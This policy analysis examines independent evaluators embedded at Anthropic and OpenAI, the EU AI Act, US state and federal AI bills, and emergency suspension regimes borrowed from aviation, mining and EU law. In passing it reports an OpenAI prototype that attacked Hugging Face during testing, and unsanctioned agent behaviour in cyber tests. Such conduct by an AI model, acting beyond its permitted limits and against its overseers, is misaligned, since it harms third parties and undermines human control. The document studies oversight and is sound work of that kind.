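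METR had already published a list of what such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the list includes running all the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, METR could interview staff but could not run the main model, and how training had produced the behaviour was out of scope.

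METR also admits to a conflict of interest unrelated to fees. Its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting investigators in future, and they write that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Murrie's experts, who also hoped for future work, may have had a similar problem. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't depend on developers for money, but it still needs their permission to investigate.

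### What became of the embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. The model that did most of the damage was a prototype OpenAI never meant to release.

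The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. On 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its talks, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

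Ten days later, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute these in public, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

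This is a big improvement on earlier reviews. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the nonpublic evidence from its previous review consisted of five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to about two dozen questions.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but it presumably wants to keep the partnership.

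OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Apollo will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests.

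The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* are much more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on each request for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce takes no fee and says its access is not "employee-like". It is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it could not have told the public about the prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

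The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which could act on them without publicity. Transluce will also publish what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know if the assessment is missing something important.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks these are good assessors doing valuable work, but he argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the pilot falls well short of what Altman promised. He quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet and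 that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to an NPR report copied in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Access to employees matters because they know what an outsider should ask about. While OpenAI was finalising these contracts, it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, employees who aren't sure what they may tell an assessor will probably say very little.

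### Government testers compared with private ones

CAISI and UK AISI don't need an AI company's money, which is their main advantage over a firm like Accenture. But they get access to unreleased models by agreement, much as the nonprofits do.

| Assessor | Who pays | What it can see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US government | What the company agrees to share | The government, within its agreements with companies |
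| UK AISI | British government | What the company agrees to share | The government, within its agreements with companies |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Nearly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | METR, apart from narrow redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Not OpenAI, which covers only computing and workspace | Selected models, tests and records | Transluce, apart from redactions and internal-only models |
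| SecureBio at Anthropic | Undisclosed | One chapter of a Risk Report | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled when announced | Not settled when announced |

No assessor in the table can compel a company to hand over a model or a document. CAISI has some informal leverage because it belongs to the department that restricted Fable 5, so a company may find it wise to cooperate. But a company that expects the department to punish it also has a reason to show CAISI less.

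Government testers have the most freedom when they don't need a developer's permission to test a model. Anybody can test a model whose weights are public, as CAISI did in 2025 when it published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By contrast, the public knows CAISI's opinion on Fable 5 only through Anthropic. A government body can still report awkward results about companies it depends on for access, as UK AISI did in an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during cyber tests. But both bodies answer to governments that want AI investment, a pressure that METR and Transluce don't face.

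Private evaluators currently seem able to see more than government testers of how companies build and use their models, at least at Anthropic, which matters for risks that arise before release. Government testers may have secret intelligence about attackers, which matters more for judging how severe a jailbreak is. Neither group could have judged the Fable 5 finding properly without some help from the other.

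### When the owner stops cooperating

All this oversight depends on the owner's goodwill, and critics worry that the owner will stop cooperating when oversight matters most. Suppose a company values its reputation for openness at 50, in whatever unit. Letting an evaluator publish an ordinary flaw does it 10 units of harm, so it cooperates. If the evaluator then finds something that would delay the company's stock market listing, doing 500 units of harm, the company has a strong incentive to call the evidence confidential or narrow the scope of the review. Twenty smooth reviews of ordinary flaws would therefore be weak evidence of how the company will behave when a review finds a serious one.

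OpenAI's conduct after the Hugging Face attack seems to contradict this, because it gave METR more data than it had planned, during one of its worst crises. But the attack was already public, and refusing would have looked terrible. The Medicare files may be a better test, because OpenAI apparently knew about them before the government did. OpenAI took at least ten days to tell the affected party. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI delayed telling them rather than refusing to.

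Defenders of self-judgement reply, with some justification, that only the owner has the access and knowledge to judge a finding quickly. METR and Redwood took four weeks to publish after agreeing terms with OpenAI, from 29 July to 26 August, even though OpenAI cooperated and AI did much of the reading. In June, by Anthropic's account, the government gave it 90 minutes to withdraw two models. No outsider starting from scratch could assess a jailbreak in that time. OpenAI, by contrast, could cut off access to the model behind the attack without asking anyone's permission.

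But this argument for letting the owner act first doesn't show that the owner's severity rating should be final. The owner isn't always quick, either. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI announced that its models had carried it out.

Embedded evaluators also weaken the argument from speed. Six people who already have laptops, clearance and a working knowledge of the systems could start examining a finding the same day, alongside the company's own staff. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the evaluators' findings have little influence on decisions. So far neither company has promised to follow its evaluators' conclusions, and the evaluators' main way to apply pressure is to publish, which may come too late in an emergency.

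Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the supervision of large banks, where regulators keep permanent examiners on site, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison is apt for access, but a bank doesn't choose its examiners and can't remove them, and they report alarming findings to an authority that can order the bank to act. Anthropic chose METR, which has no such authority behind it. A company can't create that authority by granting more access, because the power has to come from a legislature.

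## What powers do current AI laws and pending bills give to whom?

The European Union can order a company to withdraw an AI model after following steps set out in its AI Act. US state laws mostly make companies publish safety plans and report incidents. Congress hasn't passed a law on frontier models, but several pending bills would let a federal official suspend such a model.

### One case through the EU's AI Act

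The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its strictest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a label that normally applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties, mainly through its AI Office. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a month after Fable 5 came back.

Suppose a jailbreak makes one of these models give usable help with attacks on power grids. The researcher who finds it can't start a formal case. She has to persuade the scientific panel, a group of experts selected by the Commission who must be independent of AI companies. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert", with reasons, if it suspects "a concrete identifiable risk at Union level". A company that builds products on the model can complain to the AI Office directly, but only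 about a breach of the Act. The EU's whistleblower directive protects employees who report breaches.

The Commission doesn't have to act on the alert. If it takes up the case, it can demand the owner's documents under Article 91. The AI Office can then evaluate the model under Article 92, or the Commission can appoint independent experts, including panel members, to do it. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code, whereas METR and CAISI have to negotiate for access. But Article 92 doesn't stop the Commission from appointing an expert who backed the alert and would then be judging her own finding.

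Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission "request" that a model's owner reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Commission can fine an owner who refuses. Oddly, it may request measures to reduce the risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it may request a recall wherever that is "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires any such decision to be proportionate, so a recall without an evaluation would probably be hard to defend in court. The owner can also offer to fix the problem, and the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case.

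Article 94 gives the owner the same procedural rights as the EU's general rules on product enforcement. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally give the owner at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the owner as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. By comparison, Anthropic says the US government gave it 90 minutes in June.

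Under Article 101, the Commission can fine an owner that breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of the owner's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could pay up to €1.2 billion. The owner can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but it normally stays in force unless a judge suspends it. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. For a recall, they review only whether the decision was lawful.

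The Commission therefore selects the panel, runs the evaluation, chooses the remedy and sets the fine. The EU gave the scientific assessment of food safety to a separate authority, EFSA, but did not do the same for AI. The Commission has also long investigated, judged and fined companies in competition cases, and the courts have accepted this because companies can appeal. An appeal is less useful for a suspended AI model, because the General Court often takes more than a year to decide and the model may be obsolete by then.

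No restriction, recall or fine under these powers appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so it is too early to say how independent the evaluations will be in practice.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and the public can report incidents too. The attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to suspend a model.

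A finding like Amazon's would probably not count as an incident. The definition covers harm that a catastrophic risk has already caused, certain thefts of model weights or losses of control that hurt people, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk. A jailbreak that a tester finds before anyone exploits it is none of these.

The whistleblower section of SB 53 applies before any harm occurs and protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not punish such an employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk if she has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. She may report it to the attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague who can investigate. If she shows in court that her report contributed to her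 dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

The list of people an employee may tell under this section of the law does not include outside evaluators. The section might therefore give little help to an employee in the position Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak describe, who believes the company fired him for how he communicated with evaluators. Other laws could still protect him.

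New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers with SB 315, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026), a newsletter on Washington policy. The developer presumably hires and pays the auditor, as in the similar federal bill discussed below. If so, Illinois uses the same arrangement that produced many false passes in Gujarat.

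Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the attorney general would have licensed private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm. The developer could have picked any licensed organisation, so one with a reputation for leniency might have attracted the most customers. AB 1405, another 2025 California bill, proposed a way to report AI auditors' misconduct and a public register of auditors, which would help people spot bad ones but not stop developers from choosing them.

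### Two voluntary federal schemes

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA are to develop classified tests to decide which models qualify. By its own terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, so a company can decline. A company that takes part has no formal right to see or challenge the government's assessment.

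The order also sets up a clearinghouse to identify, check and help fix software flaws. This would help maintainers when an AI model finds a bug in their program, but it would not settle a dispute about a jailbreak of the model itself.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The promises are not legally enforceable, and the accord gives the government no new power over AI models. A company that disagrees with its auditor can't appeal, but it can ignore the auditor.

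Both schemes formally let the owner decide the remedy, but the government can apply pressure by other means. One example is the export-control letter Anthropic received ten days after the June order.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It grew out of their broader June draft, the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a group of legal scholars, called that draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but thought Congress should not pass it without changes.

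The bill would require every large developer to hire an auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", or verifier, to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. In the earlier threshold arithmetic, the verifier would therefore have to weigh C against p × H, not just estimate p. A verifier that depends on the developer for its income would be making a value judgement that arguably belongs to an elected body.

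Developers would choose and pay both the auditors and the verifiers. An auditor and a large developer could not own a financial stake in each other, and the fee could not depend on the result. The Commerce Department would license verifiers and could revoke a licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be unsafe. But the risk of losing their certificates did not keep auditors in Gujarat honest.

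The bill allows something like the repeat measurements that helped in Gujarat. The department could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. A lenient verifier would run a real risk of exposure if the department ordered these assessments at random and used a different verifier, but the bill requires neither. ARI, an advocacy group, wants the government to provide the assessments at first and hand them to approved private firms only once a healthy market exists.

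A verifier would send its report to the developer and the department at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say what it will do about any recommended correction, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether that is enough. As written, the bill would fine a developer for failing to respond, but not for responding that it won't make the correction. That could change, because the department would also have to write rules on when corrections become mandatory.

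A verifier that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It counts help with weapons, including cyberweapons, only if that help is "not publicly available". It also excludes information that people can find in a similar form outside AI models.

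These two rules would have led to a dispute over Fable 5. Anthropic could have argued that the help was publicly available because Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 also gave it. The government could have replied that the bill deliberately excludes other AI models from its test of whether information is already public. Congress could settle this in one sentence. That sentence would matter more than most of the bill's definitions because it would determine whether developers of equally dangerous models can defend their own by pointing to the others.

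The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, and could make the restriction depend on specified safeguards, in effect ordering a particular correction. A first, provisional order would last up to 45 days and would not need a technical assessment. The Secretary would have to give the owner notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk was too imminent. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it.

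The owner could ask for a hearing within 10 days of a provisional order, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. Had these terms applied in June, Anthropic would have seen the information behind the order, the Secretary would have had to show that the evidence was adequate, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days.

But the Secretary would find the risk, issue the order and rule on the objection to it. The Secretary could appoint an officer to conduct the hearing, but the bill doesn't require the officer to be independent of the staff who prepared the order. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but wouldn't need that official's agreement. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions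 and lets the Secretary fill it. A final order would need a technical assessment only if the Secretary had published methods for making one, so the Secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing any.

Under this bill, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A suspension as short as Fable 5's could end before any judge looked at the evidence, and possibly before the Secretary ruled.

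The bill would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An owner could sue over an attempt to do so another way. But the government might argue that an export-control letter addresses foreign military intelligence, not catastrophic risk, so the rule may not block such letters.

The bill gives little to outsiders who find a flaw. Members of the public could report critical safety incidents, but the department would not have to review their reports, and the definition of such incidents again leaves out most jailbreaks. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft, which its sponsors later split into separate bills, included whistleblower protections, according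 to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Another House bill, described in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333*, would have NIST, the standards institute, support voluntary reporting and tracking of AI flaws. That would create a place to report findings like Amazon's, but not an assessor with the power to settle disputes about them.

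### Congress after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and the new members take office in January 2027. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

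The main change is in how far the bill would override state law. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the July version's targets. The new version would override only weaker state laws, so Illinois could keep a stricter audit rule. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not released the bill text a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

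Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. It would give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) the power to order a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and intelligence officials. Developers would have to report incidents within 15 days, and defying an emergency order could cost them $20 million a day. Giving DHS this power would keep it out of the Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). That separation is an advantage if the two departments consult each other honestly.

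However, the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside red-teaming and other structured tests. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. As Broadband Breakfast suggests, the bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. Amazon's researchers were also testing, so the bill probably would not cover their finding either.

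On 18 November, Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the board could examine serious incidents and recommend changes, but it could not regulate or enforce, and its reviews would not assign liability. Like the NTSB, it would assess incidents without deciding the remedy. A majority of its members would have to vote to open an investigation.

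The board would sit inside CISA, though, which is part of DHS. If DHS also gained the power to shut down models, the board might have to investigate its own department's decisions. ExecutiveGov reported that the Trump administration abolished an earlier board of this kind, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in January 2025. That board was set up under an executive order. A board created by Congress would be harder to abolish, but DHS could still give it too few staff or too little money.

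Other proposals are less developed or less likely to pass. Senator Mark Warner and two fellow Democrats introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act before the election, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Two Democrats and a Republican in the House announced a legislative outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write and enforce safety rules, and a pause on advanced AI development until the department is ready, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

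California may act first. On 18 November, its governor's office published recommendations that include state safety standards and an emergency shutdown power. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that authorising a shutdown in law is easier than specifying what evidence should trigger one.

### What the companies propose

In June, OpenAI published a blueprint under which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models but could not block their release (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). This separates assessment from the release decision, which stays with the model's owner.

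Under a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated, outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk from a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the department could then act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

Anthropic's draft has the clearest separation of any American proposal, because an official who wants a suspension would have to convince a judge outside the administration. This is unsurprising from a company that had just been through the Fable 5 suspension. The draft also sets a high threshold, with the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act, and Amazon's finding might not have met it. A judge would need technical help to decide whether a finding met the threshold, and would probably rely on evaluators whom the developer may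 have hired.

Anthropic's position may still be changing. In an outline published on 30 November, Dario Amodei called for independent safety testing and for government power to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who may raise a finding | Who assesses it | Who can order a remedy | Owner's hearing or appeal |
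|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | Scientific panel; companies using the model, for breaches | AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | Commission | Normally 10 working days to respond; EU courts |
| California's SB 53 (in force) and New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers, for incidents; in California also the public and protected employees | Mainly the developer; state officials review reports | Courts can impose fines; no express power to suspend | Court case before a fine |
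| Illinois' SB 315 (passed) | Auditor | Independent auditor, yearly | The auditor only reports | Not a suspension regime |
| June executive order (voluntary) | Government testers | Federal agencies | Nobody | None |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | Company staff and auditor | External auditor | The company | None needed |
| FRONTIER Act, July text (pending) | Verifier; developers and the public, for incidents | Verifier, then Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | Hearing under the Secretary; court only after a final order, except on constitutional claims |
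| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | Developer, for incidents | DHS, after consulting others | DHS | Not specified in published summaries |
| ROOT CAUSE Act (pending) | The board chooses incidents | The board | Nobody | Not needed, as the board only recommends |
| Anthropic's draft bill (not introduced) | Registered evaluators | Evaluators, then Commerce Department | Federal judge | The judge decides before the model stops |

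## Who may act first when waiting could be dangerous?

Attackers could misuse a dangerous model within hours, but independent assessors usually need days or weeks. METR and Redwood took four weeks to report on the Hugging Face attack, even with OpenAI's cooperation. If separating the jobs means that nobody may act until an assessor has finished, people could get hurt in the meantime, which is probably the best argument against separation.

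When waiting could be dangerous, other fields use interim measures, which are temporary remedies that take effect before anyone has fully assessed the danger. One body acts at once, and another checks its decision soon afterwards.

### What a day of delay costs

Suppose a tester reports on a Friday evening that a jailbreak may help attackers break into hospital computers. An independent assessor needs 10 days to find out whether it really gives them anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Let p be the probability that it does, h the harm per day if it does and the model stays up, and c the cost per day of suspending the model. Suspending it during the assessment is right on average if

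p × h > c

If p is 5%, h is 600 and c is 20, leaving the model up causes an average loss of 30 a day, and suspending it causes a loss of 20. Over 10 days, suspension reduces the average loss by 100, even though there is a 95% chance that it will prove unnecessary. The model should stay up only if p is below about 3.3%.

The length of the assessment doesn't affect which choice is better, but it does affect how much is lost through the suspension. If the assessor finished in 3 days, the loss would fall from 200 to 60. Anyone who argues for acting first therefore also has a reason to want a quick review.

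A full suspension is often not the best interim measure. Suppose the owner could block questions about hospital software from everyone except verified security professionals. This would cost 4 a day and prevent 90% of the harm. The table gives the average cost per day, including any harm that is not prevented.

| Interim measure | p = 0.5% | p = 5% | p = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 30 | 240 |
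| Block the risky questions | 4.3 | 7 | 28 |
| Suspend the model | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Blocking the questions has the smallest expected loss when p is between about 0.7% and 27%. A decision-maker who can only suspend the model or do nothing will often have only bad options.

The daily harm, h, also depends on who knows the technique. If the tester has told only the owner, h may be close to zero for a while, which gives the assessor time to work. If attackers already have the technique, the first few days may be the worst. Amazon kept its technique private in June, so the case for acting within hours depended heavily on an unconfirmed report that a Chinese-linked group had already used it.

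Finally, somebody has to estimate p. An official who bears only 5% of the cost of a suspension would count only 1 of the 20 a day, so she would suspend the model whenever p exceeded 0.17%. She may still be the right person to act on Friday evening, but somebody else should check her decision the following week.

### Emergency orders in aviation

The FAA can suspend or revoke the certificates of pilots, airlines and manufacturers, and the holder can appeal to the NTSB. Under *Amendments, modifications, suspensions, and revocations of certificates* (49 U.S.C. 44709, 2009), an appeal normally puts the order on hold. But if the FAA tells the NTSB that there is an emergency and that safety requires immediate action, the order takes effect at once. The FAA must still give the holder its reasons, but it doesn't have to hear the holder's response before acting.

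The holder then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review whether an emergency exists, and the Board has 5 days to answer. It must decide the whole appeal within 60 days. The NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, updated in February 2026, gives the same limits for the emergency review.

Under part 821 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the FAA has two days to reply to the holder's reasons. One of the Board's judges then decides, from the written filings alone, whether suspending the order would probably endanger aviation safety. Neither side can appeal this ruling to the Board, but the judge must schedule a hearing on the full case within 30 days of the holder's appeal of the order.

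Congress added the five-day review in 2000. Before that, certificate holders had to wait for the full appeal while the order stayed in force. According to AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”*, the pilots' unions and airline associations that supported the change said holders had no due process. When the NTSB made its rules permanent in 2003, it declined to let its members review the judge's ruling, partly because a second review would hardly fit into five days.

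With the same rights, Anthropic could have had a ruling by 19 June, well within the 18 days the export controls were in force. It might still have lost, because the judge has to assume that the facts alleged in the FAA's order are true, although both sides may submit evidence on whether those facts amount to an emergency. If the Commerce Department had alleged that the bypass let users build cyberweapons, a judge applying this rule would almost certainly have upheld the department's order.

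The assumption makes sense in aviation because nobody can hold a trial in five days. But an assessor with access to an AI model could rerun the disputed prompts in that time and try the same tasks on weaker models. A quick review of an AI suspension could therefore test the most important facts instead of assuming them.

### Withdrawal orders in mines

Under section 817 of title 30 of the U.S. Code, a US Labor Department inspector who finds an "imminent danger" in a mine must order people out of the affected area, except for a few such as those needed to make it safe. The inspector decides how far the danger extends and gives the mine's operator a signed, detailed description of it. If a danger is not yet imminent but nobody can effectively fix it, the department must investigate and offer a public hearing before it closes anything.

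The operator can challenge the order before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, which is independent of the Labor Department (Code of Federal Regulations, *Scope; applicability of other rules; construction*). An expedited hearing needs only four days' notice. But the order has no expiry date, and neither the commission nor a court may put it on hold while the case continues. Congress evidently put miners' lives ahead of keeping the mine open. The same rule would be harder to justify for an AI model, because a suspension affects far more people and an inspector can't see the danger by walking around.

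The miners' representatives can also go to the commission, for example to ask it to reinstate an order they think an inspector lifted too early. The NTSB procedure gives passengers no such right. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 in June, nobody speaking for the potential victims of a cyberattack had a formal way to object. If only the owner can request a review, reviewers will catch needless suspensions but not suspensions that are lifted too early.

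The U.S. Code's *Entitlement of miners to full compensation* also requires the mine operator to pay miners who were on shift and lost work because of an order, even if the order turns out to be wrong. If the government had to compensate an AI company for an unjustified suspension, officials would have a reason to consider the cost, but they might also hesitate when a suspension was justified.

The commission's main weakness is that its reviews depend on staffing. It had an average of about 1,400 pending cases between 2000 and 2005 and more than 17,500 by 2010, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process* (2026). In May 2026 the Trump administration fired a commissioner, closed an office and dismissed dozens of staff. In late August, *Mining Matters* (2026), a podcast by the law firm Fisher Phillips, warned that the commission could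 soon have too few members to decide cases.

An American review body for AI could have the same problem. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove the leaders of independent agencies, though it applied a different rule to the Federal Reserve in another case, as Votebeat's *Trump fires all Election Assistance Commission members, leaving agency unable to act* (2026) reports. If a new agency overturned a president's suspension of an AI model, the president might fire its leaders. Federal judges are safer reviewers in this respect because the president can't dismiss them.

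### Provisional measures in Europe

European food law lets officials act without showing that a danger is imminent. Under Article 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), they must first assess the available information and identify a possible harm to health. If the science is still uncertain, they may take provisional measures until they have enough information for a fuller assessment. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than necessary.

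Officials must also review the measures within "a reasonable period of time", which depends on the danger and on what evidence is missing. A fixed deadline would be difficult for food, since some animal studies take years. It would be much easier for a jailbreak, because testers can often produce the missing evidence in days.

EU competition law requires more evidence and is much slower. On 9 June 2026, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival companies' AI assistants. The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives two conditions for such an order. The company must appear at first sight to have broken competition law, and there must be an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

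The Commission had opened its investigation in December 2025. In February it told Meta that it was considering interim measures, which gave Meta a chance to reply. In April it revised its plans after Meta replaced its ban with a fee. The order was only the second of its kind, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* attributes this rarity to the fairly high standard of proof.

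Six months would be far too long to wait over a dangerous jailbreak. The content of the order is a better precedent, since the Commission told Meta to restore its pre-October 2025 terms. The equivalent for an AI model that runs on its owner's servers would be to switch users back to the previous version, which would disrupt them much less than losing the service.

The European Commission's interim order against Meta can last up to three years while the investigation continues (MLex, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). Meta said it would appeal (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). But the Commission itself investigates the case, imposes the interim order and makes the final decision.

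### Five conditions for acting first

These regimes suggest five conditions for an interim measure: a stated threshold of evidence, the narrowest measure that works, an expiry date, fast outside review, and a duty to gather the missing evidence. None of the four regimes meets all five well.

| Regime | Threshold | Scope | Expiry | Outside review | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency order | Safety requires immediate action | May cover only part of a certificate | None, but the Board must decide an appeal within 60 days | NTSB judge, within 5 days of a request | FAA must file its case within days |
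| Mine withdrawal order | Imminent danger | Only the dangerous area | None | Separate commission, but it can't pause the order | Inspector describes the danger in writing |
| EU food law | Possible harm, uncertain science | No more restrictive than necessary | None, but officials must review it | Courts | Measure applies pending further information |
| EU competition law | Apparent breach and urgent risk of irreparable harm | In Meta's case, a return to earlier terms | In Meta's case, three years at most | Courts | Commission continues its investigation |

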